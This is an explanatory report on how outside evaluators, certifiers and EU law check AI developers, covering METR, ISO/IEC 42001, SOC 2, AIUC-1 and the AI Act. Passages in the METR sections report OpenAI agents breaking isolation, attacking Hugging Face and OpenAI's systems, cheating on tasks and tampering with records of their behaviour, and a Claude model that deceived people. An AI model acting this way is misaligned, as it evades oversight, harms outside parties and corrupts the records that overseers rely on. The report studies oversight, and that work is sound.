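METR also wanted to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had managed only one such interview by the time it published, and found no major inconsistency. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

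An earlier draft of the review raised six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version raises three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. Anthropic had addressed many of the criticisms by improving its report, which is what should happen in an audit. But the counts would also fall if a developer talked an evaluator out of its criticisms. Anthropic reviewed the text under a non-disclosure agreement and asked for no changes.

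Anthropic had more formal power over the next review, of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR describes the veto as part of a trial arrangement and wants developers' rights in future reviews to be limited to removing sensitive information. Anthropic did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR states that the missing details do not matter to its main conclusions.

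METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but bluntly criticised the reasoning. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a model that knew it was being tested. It also criticised Anthropic's evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Five of them had at first said that the model could already do this or was likely to be able to within three months, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 thought the model could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. METR thought that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five employees.

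METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report. The later version lists the two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped because Anthropic had revised the report. In May, METR (2026) again published two versions of a review, this time of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and advised readers to use the original. Outsiders can therefore see which criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic responded, but they cannot check every reason, because METR withdrew a few after Anthropic sent it private information.

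METR's confidence in its verdict on Opus 4.6 came partly from customers having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A pre-deployment evaluation could not have used that evidence. A review after release gives the evaluator more time and information, but it comes too late to stop the release.

### METR inside OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

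The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was fair, and the design had contributed, because many of the tasks were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and similar behaviour during training since May. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

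Because training was excluded, the public has only OpenAI's word on where the behaviour came from. In its own account, published on the same day, OpenAI described increasingly frequent complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the main model involved. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, OpenAI stated that training had then reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not check it.

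A month before its report, METR listed what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the list, and the table compares it with what METR got.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
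| Complete transcripts or copies of the test environment | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Experiments that remove some training data to see its effect | Nothing |

OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the research model too. That may well have been sensible after such an incident, but it meant that nobody independent could reproduce the behaviour.

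OpenAI improved some of METR's access because METR complained. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After METR's drafts pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected more simply and broadly. A developer that wants a credible report has reason to fix weaknesses that the evaluator is free to mention.

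METR also depended on OpenAI for its tools. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and OpenAI eventually raised METR's usage limit tenfold. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

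OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

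OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. In a footnote, METR explains that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It admits that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

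A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

### Have evaluators softened their findings?

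No public evidence shows that METR, Apollo or the UK institute has changed a main conclusion to please a developer, but there is direct evidence of smaller effects. METR admits in its footnote that concern for access influenced how it presented its findings, though outsiders cannot tell which sentences changed or by how much. Epoch's contract delayed the disclosure of a conflict of interest. Anthropic's veto and OpenAI's control over the scope would have let them do more, but there is no sign that either company used this power to reverse a verdict.

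Evaluators have also reported unfavourable findings about developers' models. Apollo advised Anthropic in 2025 not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published that advice in its system card and released a later version. METR reported that the OpenAI agents tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. If these evaluators were only protecting their access, they would probably have omitted such findings or made them vaguer.

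The absence of a known scandal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can veto a report before the public sees it, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluator from complaining. The best-known examples also come from developers that chose to publish a lot. Anthropic reduced the risk of an unnoticed veto in the Opus 4.6 review by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way, so readers would have noticed if the report had never appeared.

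Gujarat's backchecks could answer this question for pollution because a second team could measure the same chimney. A comparable test for AI would have a second evaluator, with nothing to lose by criticizing the developer, repeat some of the work with the same access. Publishing evaluators' drafts alongside the final reports would take less work, but it would miss any criticism that an evaluator decided not to write down.

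### Tests that need no permission

Evaluators can test a released model as ordinary customers. For example, a security company could measure how often different developers' AI agents cheat on the same tasks and publish the results. The developer with the worst score could not block the study, and the company could include developers that would never have invited it to test them.

Tests of publicly released models come too late to prevent a harmful release. Safeguards can hide what the model would do without them, and Charnock and colleagues note that usage limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Evaluators also cannot test models that a company uses only in-house. Public testing doesn't guarantee independence either, since a tester may sell other services to the companies it ranks.

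Even evaluators who use a model as ordinary customers need a kind of permission. Many safety researchers try to break a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of use commonly forbid. A developer that dislikes the results could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

Public tests are most useful alongside tests that rely on privileged access. If an invited evaluator finds a model unusually honest and a public tester finds that it cheats constantly, one of them has probably missed something or tested a different version.

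### Do security and secrecy justify the limits?

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator that can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model or reveal how to get around those safeguards. Evaluators who work with several developers might also accidentally pass one company's ideas to another.

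Most of these risks depend on how evaluators get access, and developers can reduce them without refusing access. They can let evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled connection, so that the model never leaves the company. They can also keep logs, provide temporary accounts and show the most sensitive documents only on their own premises. Evaluators can take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff. Companies already share valuable secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire.

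Developers' limited time is a better argument for a short testing period than secrecy, which is a poor one because an evaluator can leak a secret on its first day as easily as on its thirtieth. Developers' employees have to set up the access and answer questions just before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this work. Apollo would also move some of it earlier by having outsiders examine training while it is under way, which would not delay the release, according to MINT Research.

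The case for removing particular passages is stronger. METR read everything that Anthropic had cut from its public report on Opus 4.6 and judged that publishing it would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little from it. METR had minor objections. It thought Anthropic had described one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and that part of another could safely have been public. An evaluator that sees the full text can check the cuts on the public's behalf, but only if the developer cannot also censor its opinion of them.

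The need to protect secrets does not justify a veto over the whole report, because the developer can delete them from the report instead. The developer needs a veto only to block conclusions that contain no secrets, or to avoid the work of deciding which sentences contain secrets.

### Levels of access, standard contracts and safe harbours

Readers often cannot tell how much an evaluator could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

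| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months with one system, its chain of thought and some internal information | Limited confidence about that system, mostly trusting the company's statements | Already in use |
| 2 | Months with several systems, some of their internal workings, records of decisions and staff interviews | Moderate confidence about the systems and the company's practices | Expected by mid-2026 |
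| 3 | Years of work with full access to all models and authority to examine any concern | High confidence about the whole company | Needs more research |
| 4 | Continuous checks of systems, computing hardware and management | Very high confidence, including that the company is not deceiving the auditor | Needs more research |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier models and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. They count METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest audits at level 1. At level 2, auditors would also develop statistical "signatures" to check that the model they tested is the one customers get. That would address the trick PIP played on its inspectors.

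The access levels are useful for describing how much an auditor can learn. Readers also need to know whether the auditor was free to publish its findings, because a developer could grant deep access and still keep a veto over the report.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including technical access "sufficient" to assess whatever the evaluator is examining. This condition is sensible but vague, as is the EU code of practice's requirement for "appropriate" access. A developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient, and the developer controls access to the model. Charnock and colleagues try to make such terms concrete by defining three levels of access, from questioning the model to full access to its inner workings.

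Standard contracts would do more to shift power to evaluators, because they would settle these arguments before anyone knows the results. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms partly so that developers cannot shop for an evaluator that asks for less. A good contract would fix the model version, the minimum number of days for testing and the only permitted reasons for redaction. It would also let the evaluator say publicly what the developer refused to show it. Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI already has some of these terms. If most developers signed the same contract, outsiders would notice when one of them insisted on a veto. Lawyers would also spend less time negotiating each evaluation.

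A contract cannot force a developer to sign it or to invite the evaluator back. Only a legal right of access, like those in some US bills, would do that.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers who test without an invitation. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people from punishment as long as they follow certain rules. Here it would stop a developer from suing good-faith researchers or closing their accounts for looking for dangerous faults. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to those who follow established good practice, and would keep negligent auditors liable for the harm they cause. Developers could offer this protection immediately and at little cost, but it would secure access only to released models.

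### The double-blind pilot

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they test a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions and could train its next model to answer them. FrontierMath raised the same concern. The alternative is for the developer to give evaluators the model itself, which frontier developers are unwilling to do.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a way around this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small Gemini model in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (its internal numbers). AVERI used unpublished safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software,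 reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the model's answers either.

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. First, Google and the evaluator each submitted the code they wanted to run, with trade secrets blacked out. The software allowed the blacked-out parts to use only approved functions, none of which could send data elsewhere. When both sides had approved the code, the enclave received the encrypted model and the encrypted questions and ran the test. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers to its questions.

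MINT Research lists several gaps between the pilot and this design. AVERI accepted some of Google's code even though it was too complicated to inspect or restrict. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, and the check that it was running the agreed code relied on Google's services. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had been available to the public for a year and fitted on a single processor. Frontier models need many processors, and the designers have yet to show that the method works on them.

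The extra protection should slow the processor by less than 5 per cent, so computing overhead was not the obstacle. The legal work and code review took much more effort. Standard contracts would also help here.

The test could not start until Google had approved it, although the enclave kept Google from seeing the questions. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free credits from Google DeepMind and five other AI companies. Brundage has suggested that pooled industry money could pay for such audits.

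## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show, and who checks the certifier?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how safe its models are. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published the standard in December 2023. It requires a company to keep records and audit itself, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certification body checks that the company has these criteria and applies them.

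Suppose two developers find that their models help amateurs write computer viruses. One delays its release, while the other records the risk, has a senior manager accept it, and releases the model on schedule. Both can keep their certificates if they followed their own procedures.

### From scope to certificate

The company first decides which products, sites and teams the certificate will cover. It then assesses its AI risks and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it will use against them. The standard includes 38 suggested controls, such as assessing a system's impact on people and keeping logs of what it does. The company may leave out any control that it can justify as unnecessary.

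The certification body then audits in two stages. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, the first usually takes one or two days and covers policies and documents. The second takes one to three weeks. Auditors interview staff and look for evidence that the company does what its documents describe. The company gets the certificate once it has dealt with any failures they found. Shorter surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and the company must renew the certificate after three years.

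Auditors read samples, so they can easily miss uncommon faults. If one record in 100 shows that staff skipped a safety check, an auditor who reads 30 records at random has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such record.

E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy that prepares companies for certification, advertises that every client it guided to ISO/IEC 42001 passed at the first attempt. It says the process typically takes two weeks, including setting up the management system and supporting the client through both audit stages. Good preparation could explain the perfect pass rate. But a two-week-old management system has produced hardly any records, so auditors can learn little about whether staff will still follow it in a year.

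### What two certificates cover

In October 2025 the American certification firm A-LIGN certified Automation Anywhere, which sells software that automates office work. The certificate (A-LIGN, 2025) covers all the AI-based automation products and services that Automation Anywhere delivers to customers. Its scope lists AI agents, models the company built, and other developers' language models that it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

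The certificate's scope is broad, but it excludes AI tools that Automation Anywhere's staff use only in-house, because those are not products delivered to customers. It covers how the company manages its use of other developers' models, not how those developers trained them. It also doesn't report how any of the agents behaved in a test. The certificate refers to the company's statement of applicability, which a reader would need to learn which controls the company had left out.

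Amazon's cloud business, AWS, chose a narrower scope. Its first certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Automation Anywhere also uses SageMaker, an AWS service that was not among the four. A customer tracing Automation Anywhere's AI through its suppliers' certificates would therefore have found that AWS's certificate did not cover SageMaker, unless AWS had since widened its scope. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, a result that would be expected if the company was well run or if the audit was undemanding.

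Companies have honest reasons to start with a few products, but a narrow scope is also cheaper and offers fewer chances to fail. A frontier developer could certify only the products it sells and leave out the models it runs in-house, where some of the most serious risks arise. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows a simple way to prevent misunderstandings about scope, with a table marking which audit programmes cover each of the company's business products. The three programmes in the table concern security and privacy, and none is ISO/IEC 42001.

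### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. The accreditation bodies assess one another through an international association, long known as the International Accreditation Forum, whose members recognise each other's decisions, so a certificate issued under an American accreditor should count in Japan. For example, Schellman certified both AWS and Anthropic, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* lists the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) as Schellman's accreditor.

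An accreditor reviews a certifier's procedures, reads some of its files and sends assessors to watch some of its audits. This oversight is weaker than Gujarat's surprise backchecks because the certifier's staff know when an assessor is watching. Accreditors publish lists of the certifiers they have accredited but generally keep their assessment reports confidential. Partnership on AI proposes that those who oversee AI auditors publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases and set up channels for whistleblowers.

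Accreditation is also voluntary. A firm without it can legally sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the customer has to notice that the accreditor's mark is missing.

Accredited certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It concedes that a certifier's income from its clients is a potential threat to its impartiality. It deals with this threat mainly by separating roles:

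- A certifier may not advise anyone on setting up a management system, which rules out the mix of auditing and advice that Andersen sold to Enron.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, because it would then be checking its own work.
- The person who decides whether to grant the certificate must not have taken part in the audit.
- It may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper for companies that hire a particular consultant.

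ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifying AI management systems. The January 2025 final draft (ISO, 2025) widens the ban on advice to cover information security, data protection and risk management. It also forbids certifiers to get around the ban on internal audits by calling the audits "inspection, assessment or similar". Certifiers may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions, a rule that an auditor trying to help could easily break.

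The draft requires each audit team to know the kind of AI under review, such as image recognition, and the industry that uses it. It accepts that one person may not have all the necessary skills. A certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent, proportional to its clients' revenue, to cover losses from its own failures. The July 2025 edition (ISO, 2025) keeps sections on conflicts of interest, liability and competence, and has a binding annex on audit time.

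Without minimum audit times, a certifier could win customers by promising a shorter visit. In the draft, the calculation starts from the number of people who work on AI under the company's control, and auditors then adjust it for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable starting point for auditing an office, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's AI could be, because a small team can build a very capable model.

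AWS and Anthropic obtained early certificates under the general standard, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. BSI, Britain's national standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that a new certification market needs its own criteria for competence. Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard* (2025) reports that hundreds of British firms were selling AI assurance, many of which also developed AI.

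The new standard applies only to a small part of that market. Esther Mallowah of the British accountants' institute ICAEW stresses in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that it covers audits against ISO/IEC 42001, not AI audits in general. A firm that tests models for dangerous abilities does not have to follow it.

### Incentives that the rules leave in place

The client still chooses and pays the certifier. If the client finds its certifier too strict, it can transfer a valid certificate to another. Accredited certifiers are not allowed to accept a suspended certificate, so a company that expects a suspension has reason to switch before it happens.

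The ban on advice does not stop a certifier from selling other audits to the same client. Schellman, for example, offers accounting-style security reports, several kinds of certification and AI assessments. This is not improper, but it can give a certifier more reason to be lenient. Suppose a firm earns $20,000 a year in profit from a client's ISO/IEC 42001 audit and $180,000 from the same client's other audits. A harsh verdict in the ISO/IEC 42001 audit could cost the firm all $200,000, ten times the profit from that audit alone.

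Accreditors have a milder version of the same problem, because they charge the certifiers they supervise. An accreditor that expels a large certifier loses that certifier's fees. How much this matters depends partly on whether certifiers can switch accreditors. EU law gives each member state a single national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit, and certifiers must normally use the one in their own country. In the United States, several accreditors compete. A European accreditor therefore risks less business by being strict, although a monopoly may also have little reason to improve.

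An accreditor has one advantage over a certifier, which is that it can compare many audits of different companies. If one certifier passes every company in half the usual time, its accreditor is well placed to notice.

### Do older certificates predict better performance?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for researchers to know whether certified companies build safer AI. The best available evidence, from older standards that work the same way, is moderately encouraging.

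*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The weak result on injuries is not very surprising, since ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, but it is still a reason not to treat evidence of good management as evidence of safety.

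ISO 14001, the standard for managing environmental effects, is a closer comparison because it asks companies to control harm to outsiders. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for each facility's earlier emissions and history of legal compliance.

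An outsider who sees only a certificate cannot detect large differences between the companies that hold it. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that some facilities certified to ISO 14001 followed the standard thoroughly in their daily work while others did not, and that the thorough ones had better environmental results.

There is less evidence on ISO 27001, the information security standard. Researchers can look up a company's profits, but companies do not reveal every security breach, so it is hard to know whether certified companies have fewer. The same difficulty will affect studies of AI.

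None of these studies assigned certificates at random. Well-run companies are more likely both to seek a certificate and to do well without one, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this. The pollution study is the most relevant, but its facilities also faced a regulator that could fine them, whereas many AI developers face little outside pressure to meet the goals they set themselves.

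### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Business customers often ask AI companies for a SOC 2 report on their security controls, either instead of an ISO certificate or as well as one. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the SOC 2 framework, and only licensed accountants may issue the reports. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures. A Type 2 report is therefore more informative than a one-page certificate, but companies normally show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

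The SOC 2 criteria were not written for AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA is consulting on an update. A chatbot that protects its customers' data well but gives them dangerous advice could currently have an excellent SOC 2 report.

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, comes closer to testing what an AI system does. It applies to AI agents and covers risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Sensiba, one of its auditors, describes a review of the agent's code, settings and logs, followed by thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC-1 is the only one of the three schemes that would routinely catch an agent misbehaving.

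AIUC-1 also has the most complicated incentives. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. The seller also picks the auditor that reviews its documents. KPMG has had one of its agents certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. Its experience may be useful there, but as a certificate holder, it has an interest in keeping the requirements manageable.

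AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused an insured loss. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict that ordinary certifiers lack. But the incentive applies only to the agents AIUC insures and the harms its policies cover, so it does little to discourage leniency about other harms.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | How a company manages AI | Controls over information systems | One or more AI agents and the controls around them |
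| Who sets the scope | The company | The company | The company |
| Who supervises the auditor | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Other accountants, through peer review | AIUC |
| Who profits | Certifiers, consultants and accreditors | Accountants and compliance-software firms | AIUC and its auditors |

Software firms earn a lot from SOC 2 by selling platforms that automatically collect evidence of a company's controls and help it prepare for the audit. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts annual recurring revenue at about $220 million for Vanta in 2025 and $98 million for its rival Drata. Automatic collection can improve an audit because software can check every employee's account, whereas a person would check only a few.

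But a platform can become the auditor's most important customer. If it sends an accounting firm 300 clients, they may all leave when the platform recommends someone else. In that case, DeAngelo's argument for trusting firms with many clients fails.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve, an American start-up that sells such a platform, of faking compliance for its customers. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleged that the company produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, and that the auditors approved the reports without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations cover both SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Sacra puts the alleged number of nearly identical SOC 2 reports at 493.

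Delve disputes these allegations. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* describes them as unverified but specific enough to take seriously. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had taken formal action by 4 April 2026, and no official finding against Delve has become public since. This does not clear Delve, because investigations of this kind are slow and often confidential.

The AICPA has acknowledged a wider problem without naming any firm. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes the AICPA's vice president for ethics, Carl Mayes, who thinks some accountants rely "too heavily" on outside platforms. The article describes the risk that a firm gives different clients identical reports, risk assessments and tests. Such work breaks professional standards even if every client is secure, because the auditor has not looked for each client's particular risks.

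Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme undergo a peer review once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Copying could have gone unnoticed in these reviews, because a reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file cannot see that it matches another. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers to check whether a firm's timelines are plausible and, if they see warning signs, to compare several reports, often about five, from different partners.

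This should catch a firm that copies everything, but it works less well against partial copying. If half of a firm's reports follow one template, five chosen at random will include at least two copies 81 per cent of the time. If only a fifth do, the figure drops to 26 per cent. Software could compare every report a firm issues at little cost, and detection would then depend much less on chance.

In an older case, from May 2024, the SEC had seen the audit files when it charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with systemic failures in audits and reviews behind more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied paperwork from earlier audits and changed the dates. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing listed companies. A government body inspects financial audits like these, yet the failures went on for more than two years. No comparable government body inspects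 SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates.

### The case for certifying management

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it produces the records a deeper audit needs. A certified company should be able to show who approved a release, which risks that person knew about and what happened after earlier failures. An evaluator with a few weeks inside a developer cannot reconstruct this from employees' memories and old messages. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at their second level of assurance to examine records of decisions.

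Regular audits also make it harder to falsify records later. If a certifier saw a risk assessment in March, the company will struggle to replace it with a more flattering one in September. Having to show its records every year also gives a company a reason to keep writing them when staff are busy.

METR's first review of Anthropic suggests that a certificate guarantees little, but that good records could be useful. Anthropic had held its certificate for months when it gave METR an answer about chain-of-thought training that it later had to correct. It found the problem when it looked again, which would have been much harder without records of what it had done.

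Certification suits this purpose better if the scope includes training and in-house use, where evaluators most need a reliable history. If the developer also let outside evaluators read the certifier's full report, the evaluators could start from the weaknesses the certifier had found instead of spending their first week looking for them.

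## What do the EU's rules require, and how much do they leave to the developer?

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary, the EU's AI Act is law, but it does not require outside audits for most high-risk uses of AI. The Act's main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers eight areas, and in seven of them the developer assesses its own system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks, but only a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators.

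The developer makes the first judgement about whether a system is high-risk. A system used in one of the eight high-risk areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. The developer writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced the information this entry must contain. Authorities can ask to see the developer's reasoning, but nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

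### Three routes to the market

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a developer must complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out three routes, and the system's purpose determines which applies.

Employment is one of the seven self-assessed areas, so the developer of a program that ranks job applicants follows a procedure called internal control, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It compares its technical file with the rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight, and confirms that it designed the program as the file describes. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the program.

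This procedure doesn't require the developer to show the file to any outsider. If the program marks down women because the employer's past recruits were mostly men, the developer has to discover that itself, and doing so would delay its sales. A national authority can later demand the file and fine the developer, so the developer's main reason to be thorough is the chance of an inspection after the sale.

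Camera software that guesses shoppers' moods from their faces follows a different route because it is a biometric system. The type of assessment depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and companies can follow to show they comply with the law. A developer that has applied these standards in full may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the developer has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, can inspect the training data, and runs its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it.

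So even for biometrics, the Act requires an outside assessment mainly when standards are missing or the developer has not used them. Once good standards are available, a developer can follow them and do without the notified body. For systems sold to police forces or immigration authorities, a public authority replaces the notified body, so the developer cannot choose its assessor. It can still avoid an outside assessment by applying the standards in full.

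A program that detects strokes on brain scans falls under medical device law. Such software generally must already be assessed by a notified body, as ChestLink was, and the AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment. Other product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, they can still do this only if they also follow standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

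A developer that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the developer described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the seven self-assessed areas without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of assessors could become a reason to let developers keep assessing their own systems.

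### Who picks, pays and supervises a notified body?

A developer that needs a notified body "may choose any of the notified bodies", in any member state, and pays for the assessment. This is the auditee-pays model, with auditors licensed by governments. If one notified body becomes known for quick and easy approvals, developers across the EU can hire it.

The European Commission's *Article 31* page lists the main protections. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help design or market high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body needs enough permanent staff with knowledge of the relevant AI to judge any work it subcontracts. It must carry liability insurance unless its member state assumes the liability.

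These rules keep assessment separate from advice, but the client can still hire a different assessor next time. TÜV Rheinland was probably independent of PIP by the same standards. Article 31 does not limit how long a notified body may keep a client or require anyone to repeat a sample of the body's tests. It also omits a rule, found in the EU's 2008 template for product laws, that assessors' pay must not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results. Article 31's general duty of impartiality probably forbids the worst of these pay arrangements, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

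The Act does more to limit auditor shopping. A developer must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they have refused or withdrawn, so a developer cannot easily hide a refusal from the next body it approaches. But a developer can still start with the body it expects to be most lenient, and if that body approves the application, there is no refusal to report.

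Each member state approves and monitors the notified bodies on its territory. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, when a body appears to be failing, the national authority must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's approval, and the body has 10 days to tell its clients. The authority reports on the affected certificates within three months and makes the body suspend or withdraw any that should not have been issued. After a full withdrawal of approval, the remaining certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities see no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

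A government may hesitate to act against a notified body that brings business to the country, especially if the body's clients would struggle to find another. If a member state fails to correct the problem, the Commission itself can suspend the body's approval, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 37*. This is a useful safeguard against lax governments, but it depends on somebody noticing the bad assessments. Regular backchecks would provide evidence of them, but the Act lets national authorities decide whether to do anything similar.

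### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of the three routes is compulsory yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

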